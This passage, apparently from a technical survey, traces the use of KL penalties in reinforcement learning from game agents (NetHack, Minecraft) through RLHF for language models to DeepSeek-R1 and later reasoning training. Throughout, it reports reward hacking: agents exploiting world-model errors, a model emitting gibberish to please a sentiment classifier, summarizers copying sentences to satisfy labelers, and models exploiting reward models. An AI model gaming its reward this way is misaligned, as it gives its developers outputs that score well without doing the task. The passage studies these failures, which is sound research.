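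A separate experiment supports the explanation based on forgetting. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) used NetHack, a game of exploring randomly generated dungeons. They started with a network that imitated AutoAscend, a rule-based program, so the anchor was not human, as with the volleyball drones. The network scored just over 5,000 points and rarely left the first level. Ordinary RL made it worse, and it did not recover. With a KL penalty that compared the two policies in the same order as VPT's, its score passed 10,000. In tests from saved positions deeper in the dungeon, the penalty preserved skills that ordinary RL lost.

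The same penalty failed when the anchor was competent only in later parts of a task. Wołczyk and colleagues pretrained an agent on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player crosses a series of rooms, from the seventh room onward and then made it start from the first. The penalty applied wherever the agent went, so it also kept the agent close to the anchor's poor play in the early rooms. The penalty worked much better when they computed it only on situations stored from pretraining, because the agent could then change freely in the early rooms. A broad imitation policy like VPT's is less prone to this failure, since its data cover both the start of the task and the later stages.

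### Dreamer 4: practice in a learned game

VPT's agent practiced in the real game for more than a million rounds, but in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4 without letting it play the real game. Using 2,541 hours of the VPT contractors' recordings, they first trained a world model, a network that predicts the next video frames from earlier frames and the player's actions. They then trained this model to imitate players' actions on 20 tasks, such as mining iron ore, and to predict when a task was complete.

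RL took place entirely inside the world model. Each practice run began with a recorded situation. The policy chose actions, the world model generated what followed, and the network's own predictions of success supplied the reward. The penalty was KL(π ‖ p) toward a frozen copy of the cloned policy, with λ = 0.3. Hafner and colleagues chose this order of π and p, the reverse of VPT's, to keep the policy within reasonable behavior.

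They tested the agent in 1,000 hour-long games of real Minecraft:

| Item obtained | Behavior cloning alone | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ore | 62.9% | 66.7% |
| Iron ingot | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0.0% | 0.7% |

The diamond result is a difference of seven games to none. If RL had made no difference, all seven would have come from the same group by chance about one time in 64. The gain in iron pickaxes is much firmer evidence. In successful games, RL also cut the average time to an iron pickaxe from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes.

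VPT found diamonds far more often, and in a sixth of the time, but only after extensive practice in the game. Dreamer 4 also had help with planning, because during the tests it followed a list of 25 subtasks, from collecting logs to mining diamonds. RL therefore had to improve how it carried out each subtask, but not their order.

Training in a world model adds the risk that the agent will learn to exploit the model's errors. Suppose opening and closing the inventory sometimes made an iron ingot appear in the predicted images. RL would reinforce those key presses, although they would achieve nothing in the real game. Such errors are plausible, since Dreamer 4's world model has a context of only 9.6 seconds, and items in its predicted inventories sometimes change or become unclear. Dreamer 4's reward was also predicted, so the policy could exploit errors in that too. BRBot had a similar problem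 in Diplomacy, where it learned to rely on the mistakes of simulated opponents.

The penalty should reduce this risk, because it discourages the actions for which the world model has the least data. Hafner and colleagues also avoided training the world model mainly on successful play, because that would have made its predictions too optimistic. The gains in real Minecraft show that much of what the agent learned was not an exploit. But the researchers didn't test the agent without the penalty, so they can't tell how much it contributed.

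Dreamer 4 is weaker evidence that the penalty protects unrewarded skills, because it had another safeguard. RL trained only the small output networks that choose actions and estimate future reward. The main network stayed frozen, so RL couldn't overwrite what that network had learned about Minecraft.

### Later agents, with and without the penalty

By 2026, developers were building Minecraft agents directly from language models that also process images. In *HiSTEVE 1.0*, Tang, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained one such agent on Minecraft knowledge and human play, then with RL. To preserve its other skills while RL improved its use of menus, they combined a KL penalty with continued training on recorded play. RL raised success on short tasks from 65.1% to 80.7%, with gains in mining and fighting as well as menu use. Success on long tasks stayed at 14.3%, so more reliable individual skills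 alone did not help the agent combine them.

Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *GROW*, kept the order of training but had no KL penalty in their objective. After imitation, they used RL on eight short tasks, with a reward only for verified success. They then tested the agent on hundreds of tasks that it had not practiced during RL:

| Unpracticed tasks | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and mining blocks | 41.9% | 59.2% |
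| Crafting and smelting | 21.3% | 68.2% |
| Combat | 19.8% | 47.5% |

VPT's agent stalled without a penalty, but this one improved even at tasks that earned it no reward during training. The most likely reason is that each practice task started with the necessary resources, and the imitation policy already succeeded in 10% to 45% of attempts, depending on the type of task. The agent could therefore earn rewards for smelting from the start, whereas VPT's agent had to complete many other steps first. Wu and colleagues didn't test a version with a penalty, so adding one might still have helped.

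*Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes a navigation robot whose developers froze most of its network before RL, as Hafner and colleagues had done. The robot performed clearly better without a KL penalty, probably because it could adapt more freely to obstacle arrangements that were rare in its training data.

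## The first language models trained on human preferences

In Go, StarCraft II and Diplomacy, the rules determine who wins, so an agent can earn its reward by winning. No comparable rule determines whether a melody is pleasant or a summary is good, so researchers who wanted to improve such outputs with RL had to construct a reward. They did not fully trust these rewards, which gave them a reason most developers of game agents did not have for using a KL penalty.

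### Melodies, molecules and chat

In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a small network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note. About 63% of the notes in the melodies it generated were in passages that repeated one note too often. The researchers turned rules from a composition textbook into rewards, such as a bonus for staying in key and a heavy penalty for repetition. They used RL to maximize these rewards while penalizing KL divergence from a frozen copy of the original network, with a weight equivalent to λ = 0.5.

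Earlier researchers had mostly used pretraining to give RL a workable starting point, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo. Jaques and colleagues kept the pretrained network in the objective to preserve variety and what the network had learned from real songs. They also knew that their rules captured only part of what makes a melody good. After training, excessive repetition almost disappeared, and listeners preferred the new melodies to the original network's. The researchers also trained a version on the rewards alone. The original network assigned that version's notes an average probability of about 0.026, the same as for notes picked at random from the 38 options.

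The same paper applied the method to molecules written as strings of characters, with rewards for validity and for properties useful in drugs. The model exploited the reward by repeating the single-atom molecule "N" or writing long chains of carbon, so the researchers added rules against both. Even then, it tended to produce simple molecules with many carbon atoms, and its average score on a measure of drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417. The KL penalty did little to prevent this because such a penalty discourages an exploit only to the extent that the original network gives it a low probability, and this network already gave carbon a high one.

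For *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) collected 14,232 exchanges between people and more than 40 chatbots. Most of the rewards they used to train new models were based on how the person reacted, including positive sentiment, longer conversations and laughter, measured by counting "ha"s. Another reward encouraged the chatbot to ask questions. They trained the new models only on the fixed record of exchanges, so they could not find out during training whether people disliked a new, odd reply.

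Without a KL penalty, the model asked a question on every turn and always used the maximum of 30 tokens, writing phrases such as "where did you say to me?" With the penalty, it wrote plausible sentences and became more cheerful and polite. People rated the chatbots on five qualities, for a total of up to 35 points. The penalized models scored between 14.0 and 14.7, and two versions without the penalty scored 11.1 and 11.9.

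However, according to a footnote, RL drew more positive reactions but did not raise the quality ratings above those of the pretrained model. The penalty therefore prevented most of the damage from an incomplete reward, but training on that reward did not make the conversation better.

### Choosing the best of four

OpenAI researchers next replaced these hand-designed rewards with a model of people's choices. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) used the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Two of the four tasks were to continue passages from books in a positive or a vividly descriptive style, and the other two were to summarize Reddit posts or news articles.

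For each prompt, the model wrote four outputs and a hired labeler picked the best. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these choices. It gives each output a score, and the probability that a labeler picks output i is

P(i) = exp(rᵢ) / Σ exp(rⱼ),

where the sum runs over all four. If one output scores 1 and the others 0, the predicted chance that a labeler picks it is 48%. Training adjusts the scores to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, so the researchers fixed the scale by giving the original model's outputs a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

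They then trained the language model by RL to maximize

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · log( π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) ),

where x is the prompt, y the output, π the model in training and ρ the original model. Averaged over the outputs of π, the last term is λ · KL(π ‖ ρ), so the best policy is again the anchor reweighted by exp(r/λ). If training makes an output 100 times as likely as it was, the penalty for that output is 4.6λ. At λ = 0.1, the value for news summaries, this equals 0.46 standard deviations of reward.

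The training algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much the policy changes in each update. Many small updates can still take the policy far from the original model, because PPO compares it only with its own recent version. The KL penalty limits this drift by comparing the policy with the original model throughout training.

Training runs with the same λ but different random seeds sometimes ended at very different distances from the original model, which made them hard to compare. For the style tasks, the researchers therefore chose a target for the KL divergence and adjusted λ during training:

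e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2,

new λ = λ · (1 + 0.1 · e).

λ rises when the model has drifted further than the target and falls when it is closer, by at most 2% at a time. The targets were 10 nats for positive sentiment and 6 for descriptiveness. Each continuation was 24 tokens long, so at 10 nats the model's chosen tokens were typically about 1.5 times as likely as under the original model. In VPT, λ fell on a fixed schedule and the distance was free to vary.

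### What the penalty was for

Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the KL penalty. It kept the model's choices varied, as an entropy bonus does. It also kept the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores were valid. In the style tasks, the penalty also helped define the task, because labelers judged only how positive or descriptive a continuation was, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

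AlphaStar's penalty also preserved variety in the agent's strategies. It did not have to keep the agent from exploiting a reward model, because a StarCraft win counts however strange the strategy.

To show what happens without the penalty, the researchers used an artificial reward, a classifier trained to recognize positive Amazon reviews. For every sample passage in the paper, the resulting model wrote the same continuation: "!! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" When they replaced the penalty with an entropy bonus, the text varied slightly but was still gibberish. The classifier gave both models' outputs an average score equivalent to 99.97% positive.

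The model needed the penalty to keep ordinary English more probable than other strings, because almost all random strings of tokens are nonsense. The failure of the entropy bonus shows that variety was not the penalty's main benefit here. For a similar reason, VPT replaced its entropy bonus with a penalty for departing from human behavior. The text experiment did not use a reward model trained on people's choices. Such a model might have failed in other ways, but it too would have seen few examples of gibberish.

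A coding error showed that this protection could keep text fluent but could not make up for a reward that favored the wrong content. The error reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, in such a way that training still favored natural language. Labelers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, so the model learned to write only those, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem after training had finished.

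### From good style to copied sentences

The style tasks needed little human data. Labelers preferred the continuations of a model tuned on 5,000 human choices to the original model's in 88% of cases for positive sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. Training on 20,000 choices brought no clear improvement. For sentiment, labelers preferred the model trained on human choices to one trained with the review classifier in 77% of cases.

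The same labeling service provided both the people who made the training choices and the people who judged the results. Ziegler and colleagues warn that this tests whether the model satisfied the labelers, not whether the labelers judged what the researchers cared about, a difference that turned out to be large for summaries.

After the model was tuned on 60,000 human choices, labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But the model mostly copied sentences from the source, and labelers slightly preferred a simple baseline that copied the first three sentences, choosing it over the model in 55% of comparisons on Reddit and 60% on news.

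The researchers called their models "smart copiers" because they could skip irrelevant openings. The Reddit model began its summary with the post's first three words 28% of the time overall, but only 0.2% of the time when the post opened with a word such as "hi" or "okay". The researchers also tried training the model on human-written summaries before RL, which greatly reduced copying:

| Training for summaries | Copied whole sentences (Reddit / news) | Accurate summaries out of 30 (Reddit / news) |
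|---|---|---|
| RL only | 71% / 98% | 26 / 29 |
| Human summaries, then RL | 6% / 30% | 11 / 20 |

Copying was an easy way to be accurate, since models that paraphrased often swapped names or combined facts incorrectly. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying. Labelers preferred the model trained only by RL to the one that had also learned from human summaries, choosing it in 80% of Reddit comparisons and 74% of news comparisons.

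Accuracy alone does not explain why labelers also preferred copied text to human-written summaries. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labelers used copying as a shortcut, since checking whether a sentence appears in the source is much quicker than judging a paraphrase. If so, the reward model learned the shortcut along with the intended standard, and RL made the language model better at satisfying both. The KL penalty did not prevent this, because copied sentences are still ordinary English.

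The researchers' method of collecting data made careless labeling harder to catch. For summaries, they kept asking labelers about the current model's outputs and retrained the reward model 19 times during RL. This resembles DAgger, which also asks people about the situations the learner reaches. Labelers preferred the resulting summaries about 65% of the time to those from a model trained only on choices among the original model's outputs. But the labeling had to keep pace with training, so by the time the labeling service identified a careless worker, some of that person's choices might already have influenced the reward model.

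### Better labels for summaries

A year later, several of the same researchers worked on *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), this time collecting choices in large batches instead of continuously. They trained the labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often the labelers agreed with them. When choosing the better of two summaries, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

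The team used models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters in the style of GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. They first trained the models to imitate the summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts. RL then started from this imitation policy, and the penalty measured departures from it. Training now followed the same order as in AlphaStar.

Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model about ten times as large that was trained only by imitation. Imitation taught the larger model to reproduce poor summaries along with good ones. The smaller model also learned from comparisons which summaries were better, so it could surpass both the larger model and the people whose summaries it had imitated.

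Some of the advantage came from length, because RL taught the models to write longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered the preference for the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries over the human ones by about five percentage points, to around 65%. The reward model also favored longer summaries more than people did. When an edit improved a summary by making it shorter, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time.

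Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to encourage exploration, which discouraged the model from settling on one kind of output, and to keep summaries close to those the reward model had seen. They no longer needed it to define coherence, because labelers now judged the whole summary. They also found that optimizing harder against the reward model eventually made summaries worse.

### InstructGPT

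OpenAI extended the method from summaries to general requests with InstructGPT, an immediate forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) started with GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate these demonstrations. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' answers, and the researchers used these comparisons to train the reward model. Finally, they used PPO to train the model to score well on the reward model, with a KL penalty for diverging from the model trained on demonstrations.

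Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of the desired behavior. On tasks where an answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

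Like other base models, GPT-3 did not reliably answer questions, so the small model could succeed against it without knowing more. Training on demonstrations alone corrected much of this problem. Comparing InstructGPT with a 175-billion-parameter model trained only on demonstrations is therefore a fairer measure of what the rankings and RL added, and contractors preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time.

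For the largest model, RL used only about 1.6% as much computation as pretraining. This small amount could have a large effect because GPT-3 could already do many of the tasks when prompted carefully, and RL mainly had to make it do them when asked. InstructGPT could sometimes follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code, although both were rare in the data used after pretraining.

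RL also made the model worse at some established tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. A heavier KL penalty might seem the obvious remedy, but it lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored performance on the two reading tests the researchers examined. Using the original GPT-3 as the anchor gave similar results. What worked better was to keep training on some of the original pretraining text during RL, which added a third term to the objective:

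E[ r(x, y) − λ · log( π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) ) ] + γ · E[ log π(t) ],

where E[…] stands for an average, ρ is now the model trained on demonstrations, t is a piece of pretraining text, and γ sets how much that text counts. The added term reversed the losses on the two reading tests with little loss of reward. With this mixture, InstructGPT still lagged behind GPT-3 on translation and some reading tests, but the declines were smaller.

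A likely reason is that the KL penalty compares the models only on answers to the RL prompts, which came from OpenAI's customers. If those prompts seldom require translation, the penalty does little to protect that skill. Pretraining text covers a much wider range. In Montezuma's Revenge, too, a penalty worked better when it was based on situations stored from pretraining.

InstructGPT's added term is ordinary imitation, so its training combined both orders of the KL divergence, one on the model's own answers and the other on human text. HiSTEVE, the later Minecraft agent, used a similar combination to preserve skills.

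Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT hedged too much, sometimes listing several possible answers to a simple question. They had told contractors to reward humility about uncertain claims, and they suspected that this had taught the reward model to favor hedging in general.

InstructGPT established the standard sequence of training on demonstrations, fitting a reward model and then applying RL. Developers have since added methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model, use AI systems as judges, or take rewards from automatic checks (Liu, Shi and Sun, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026).

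### Did game agents influence the method?

The citations suggest that OpenAI's penalty and the similar one in DeepMind's AlphaStar came from separate sources, and that neither lab borrowed it from the other. Ziegler and colleagues credit both papers by Jaques and colleagues for the KL constraint and cite no paper on AlphaGo. Stiennon and colleagues credit the 2019 dialogue paper, and Ouyang and colleagues follow Ziegler and Stiennon. *Sequence Tutor* credits KL control, whereas the AlphaStar paper cites work on distillation.

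The dates also make direct borrowing from the published papers unlikely. Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI published their paper in September 2019, and DeepMind announced the Grandmaster version of AlphaStar on October 30. AlphaStar's final training run alone took 44 days, so its design must have been largely settled before that paper came out. *Sequence Tutor* had appeared almost three years earlier.

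In the AlphaStar paper, Vinyals and colleagues cite papers that trained reward functions on human preferences. They compare this work to the statistic z, which guided AlphaStar toward human strategies, but do not connect it to the KL penalty. They point to AlphaGo for the overall order of training.

Some people had links to both lines of research. Tobias Pohlen co-wrote the AlphaStar paper and a 2018 paper on learning Atari games from human preferences and demonstrations, which Ziegler and colleagues cite. Jaques and colleagues thanked Timothy Lillicrap, another AlphaStar author, for discussions about RL and control. Ideas could have passed between the groups through these links, but establishing that this one did would take an account from someone involved.

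Game-playing research did contribute to another part of RLHF, learning a reward from human judgments. Ouyang and colleagues write that researchers first developed RLHF for simulated robots and Atari games, then applied it to language. The papers suggest that the KL penalty developed in parallel in the two fields.

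## Language models trained on answers that can be checked

In mathematics and programming, an automatic check can often replace the reward model. Training with such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It resembles game training more closely than RLHF does, because the check serves the same purpose as the rules of a game.

### A check in place of the rules

An automatic check, like the rules of Go, can score millions of attempts without human labor. It also stays valid as the language model changes, whereas a reward model can become unreliable. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that optimization changes which answers the language model writes, and therefore where the reward model has to extrapolate. A program that compares two numbers works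 equally well on answers unlike any it has scored before.

The analogy with games isn't exact. Winning is the whole aim in Go, but a correct final answer can follow from faulty reasoning or a lucky guess. In self-play, the opponent improves along with the agent, whereas a model can learn little more from a fixed set of problems once it always solves them. Most of those problems and their answers also come from people.

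### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the best-known example in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, R1-Zero and R1. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying RL directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, without supervised fine-tuning.

The training method was group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of answers, 16 in this case, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

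Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards ) / ( standard deviation of the group's rewards ).

Aᵢ is the advantage of answer i. Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If four of the 16 answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success on a hard question has more influence on training. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

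The full objective averages the following over the group:

min( wᵢ · Aᵢ, clip(wᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ ) − λ · KL(π ‖ p).

Here wᵢ is the answer's probability under the policy being trained, divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. The clip, taken from PPO, removes the incentive to change that probability by more than a set proportion in one round. The last term is the usual KL penalty for diverging from an anchor p.

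PPO normally needs a second large network that predicts the final reward from a partial answer. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. Guo and colleagues argue that the prediction is especially hard for long reasoning, because the model may later reverse what it has written. On mathematics problems, they found that PPO with its usual settings did much worse than GRPO, but nearly matched GRPO after tuning. Like AlphaGo's policy gradient, GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same credit for the result.

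DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for correct answers and, with equal weight, for putting its reasoning between the required markers. It avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen language models exploit them in long training runs. It also left out mathematical proofs, whose correctness was hard to determine. Its science questions were multiple-choice with four to eight options, so a random guess would earn the reward for correctness 12.5% to 25% of the time.

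The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The model also learned to write much longer solutions, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. Some of the gain depended on allowing longer solutions. When the researchers doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, accuracy and solution length jumped.

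### What R1-Zero still learned from people

Guo and colleagues skipped the demonstrations because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model explored. DeepMind had expressed a similar view about human games when it presented AlphaGo Zero. But the two companies removed very different amounts of human data:

| | AlphaGo Zero | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Starting network | Random weights | Model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens |
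| Human data removed | All game records | Written demonstrations |
| Human input that remained | The rules of Go | Web pages, e-books, problems and their answers |
| What the network learned from | Results of a tree search, and who won | Rewards for its own answers |
| Attempts in training | 4.9 million games in the three-day run | About 5.3 million answers |

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, a language model with random weights would almost never succeed, so GRPO would have no differences in reward to learn from. But a model that solves a problem 15.6% of the time has a 93% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts.

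R1-Zero was therefore closer to AlphaGo's RL policy, which also started from imitation. Like AlphaStar, it had a broad imitation stage, but it had no equivalent of AlphaStar's fine-tuning on wins by strong players.

According to Guo and colleagues, the text the model learned to imitate in pretraining included a lot of mathematics and code, which enabled it to produce plausible solutions for RL to select from. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. To rule out that RL had merely brought out reasoning copied from other AI systems, the researchers used RL to train Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before OpenAI's first reasoning model. It reached 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the version its developers had tuned to follow instructions. RL could therefore improve reasoning without material from those systems, though the model still depended on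 human mathematics.

DeepSeek had earlier failed to improve AIME scores with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, because the models became repetitive as their answers grew longer. Guo and colleagues conclude that the starting model must be large enough. The result with Qwen2-Math-7B, also a small model, suggests that the starting model's training data matter too. In Minecraft, VPT likewise learned to make iron tools only when RL began from the model fine-tuned on early-game videos.

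DeepSeek also tried a tree search modeled on AlphaGo's, but gave up on using it for training. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and limiting how many the search considered could leave it stuck on a poor line of reasoning. DeepSeek also found it hard to train a value network accurate enough to guide each step. R1-Zero was therefore trained without the kind of search that had given AlphaGo Zero better moves to imitate.

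### Why R1 brought demonstrations back

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and its training did not reward readability. For R1, the researchers therefore assembled a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. R1-Zero wrote the first drafts, and the researchers kept those that were correct and reasonably clear. Human annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more similarly, and people checked the results. These demonstrations were edited machine reasoning, whereas AlphaGo had imitated human games.

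Training then started again from DeepSeek-V3-Base:

| Model | AIME 2024 | Chinese olympiad (CNMO 2024) | Following precise instructions (IF-Eval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 88.1% | 46.6% |
| After the new demonstrations | 59.0% | 58.0% | 71.7% |
| After RL on reasoning | 74.0% | 73.9% | 72.0% |
| Final R1 | 79.8% | 78.8% | 83.3% |

The model that scored 59.0% had not yet had any RL, so its score does not show that the demonstrations damaged R1-Zero. The final R1 was far better than R1-Zero at following instructions and slightly better on the AIME, but it remained nine points behind on the Chinese olympiad. Making R1 readable may have caused that gap, although the two models differed in other ways.

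During RL, R1 also earned a reward for the share of its words in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward stopped the mixing of languages, slightly lowered performance in programming and didn't lower it in mathematics. A person reading a solution needs to understand the reasoning behind it, much as a Diplomacy player has to make sense of an ally's orders, whereas a Go opponent doesn't need to understand why AlphaGo Zero made a move.

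R1 still needed reward models for general requests. DeepSeek used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second RL stage, because training with them for longer risked R1 learning to exploit them. In comparison, R1-Zero had trained on automatic checks for 10,400 steps.

Imitation also remained better than RL for smaller models when they had a strong teacher. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME after RL alone and 72.6% after imitating solutions generated with R1.

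### Removing the penalty

R1-Zero's training kept a KL penalty, but λ was only 0.001. Ziegler and colleagues had used 0.1 for news summaries, though the two reward scales are not exactly comparable. Others soon removed the penalty.

Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University removed the penalty for moving away from the starting model in *DAPO* (2025), a modified version of GRPO. They argue that RLHF is meant to adjust a model without changing it much, whereas a model learning to reason at length can move far from its starting point, so the penalty isn't necessary. This explains why the penalty might hinder training, but it doesn't show that the penalty had no benefits.

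The DAPO experiments also don't settle whether removing the penalty helps. Starting from Qwen2.5-32B, ordinary GRPO reached 30% on the 2024 AIME and the full DAPO method reached 50%. The published breakdown lists gains from changes in clipping, the handling of overlong answers, the weighting of tokens and the choice of questions, but has no entry for removing the penalty. The largest gain, from 42% to 50%, came from skipping questions on which the sampled answers were all right or all wrong.

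DAPO had another way to keep answers varied. With the usual clip of ε = 0.2, an update stops pushing up the probability of a token that started at 0.01 once it reaches 0.012. The researchers raised the upper clip limit to 0.28 so that the probabilities of unlikely tokens could rise further.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, used PPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. Training was stable, and their 32-billion-parameter model outperformed DeepSeek's RL-trained model with the same base on three benchmarks. They emphasize that this took a tenth as many training steps, but each step used 8,192 answers, compared with DeepSeek's 512, so the run used roughly twice as many answers in total. They also updated the policy only once per batch of new answers, which may have helped keep training stable without a KL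 penalty.

*UloRL* (2025), a method for training on very long answers, followed DAPO in omitting the penalty. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) keeps a penalty for distance from the base model but, to preserve variety, measures that distance with the KL divergence taken in the opposite direction or with a symmetric variant.

### Moving the anchor

Every 400 steps, DeepSeek replaced the anchor with the latest version of the policy. This reset the penalty for moving away from the anchor to zero, so the model could move further. Guo and colleagues explain that a policy can move far from its original anchor over thousands of steps, and that resetting the anchor balances exploration against stability.

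Resetting the anchor loosens the penalty. If the first period of training reaches the penalized optimum, the policy is proportional to p(a) · exp( r(a)/λ ). With that policy as the new anchor, the second period leads to p(a) · exp( 2r(a)/λ ), which is the optimum for half the original weight. After k periods, the effective weight relative to the first anchor is λ/k. R1-Zero's run had 26 periods, which would reduce the effective weight from 0.001 to about 0.00004. In practice, the 400 steps in each period may not be enough to reach the optimum.

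*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares resetting the anchor with lowering the weight λ. To lower the weight, the researchers divided λ by i in period i and kept the original anchor, which gave both methods the same theoretical optimum. Lowering the weight worked better than keeping it fixed but not as well as resetting. The researchers attribute the difference to the reset anchor, which keeps the policy near answers found to be good in the previous period. The comparison used RLHF, where the reward is more accurate for some kinds of answers than for others.

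*FABSVer* (2026) reports a test on mathematics problems with checkable answers. With a fixed anchor, the KL divergence stopped growing late in training and the reward rose more slowly. Resetting the anchor three times raised the final reward at all three model sizes. These are training rewards, so they don't measure how much the models improved on new problems.

However, a reset also carries any unwanted behavior the policy has learned into the next anchor. If a model has started to mix languages, for example, the penalty will then help preserve the mixing.

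### Does RL stay close without a penalty?

Removing the penalty may do little harm if RL tends to stay near its starting point anyway, as *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues. In its experiments, when RL and supervised fine-tuning reached similar performance on a new task, RL had preserved more of the model's earlier abilities, even without an explicit penalty. How much a model forgot depended on its KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task. RL learns from answers the model already gives, so among the many policies that solve a task, it tends to find one close to the original. Supervised examples can pull the model much further away.

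An example with a single question shows what this tendency can and can't replace. Suppose a model answers the question correctly in one language 12% of the time, correctly in a mixture of languages 3.6% of the time, and wrongly otherwise. The always-correct policy with the smallest KL divergence from this model keeps the two kinds of correct answer in their original proportions, 77% to 23%. Its divergence is log(1/0.156), or 1.9 nats. A policy that always answers correctly in a mixture of languages earns the same reward, but its divergence is 3.3 nats.

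Even a very light penalty makes the first policy better than the second. Without a penalty, only the tendency described in *RL's Razor* favors the first. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the objective then no longer refers to the original model, which makes catastrophic forgetting possible.

The VPT and NetHack agents did much worse without a penalty, which shows that this risk is real. Language models may be less vulnerable if they can already solve some of the training problems, as the Minecraft agent GROW could.

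*FABSVer* also provides evidence that the penalty is not redundant. Moving the anchor made more difference than it should have if the models would have stayed close to the original anchor anyway. *RL's Razor* shows that RL moves a model less than supervised fine-tuning does for the same gain, but a long training run can still move it far from where it started.

### Practice in 2026

Papers from 2026 follow no single standard for regularization in RLVR. In June, *Sparsity Curse* (2026) described a KL penalty as a common addition. In October, the theoretical paper *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) still included a penalty for moving away from a fixed anchor in its objective. In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, He, Qu and colleagues (2026) say the choice to use the penalty depends on the task, and cite verifiable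 rewards as a case where developers can omit it.

For RLHF, He and colleagues propose an anchor that moves gradually. They penalize distance from both the initial policy p₀ and the current policy pₜ, which amounts to using a single anchor proportional to p₀^α · pₜ^(1−α), where α sets the weight of the initial policy. In a helpfulness test, a language model judge preferred the resulting answers to the initial model's 88% of the time, compared with 81% for ordinary PPO.

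Some developers use the penalty for only part of training. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied R1-Zero's approach to a model with a trillion parameters. In the first RL stage, they raised the probability of reasoning steps that the base model rarely produced, and used a penalty for moving away from a frozen anchor to keep training stable. They then sampled several solutions to each problem, kept the shortest correct one, removed redundant parts and fine-tuned the original base model on the results. They explain that the next RL stage had no KL penalty because the model was by then a strong starting point, and a penalty would have restricted its exploration unnecessarily. The developers of VPT and the Melee agents had also relaxed their penalties as training progressed.

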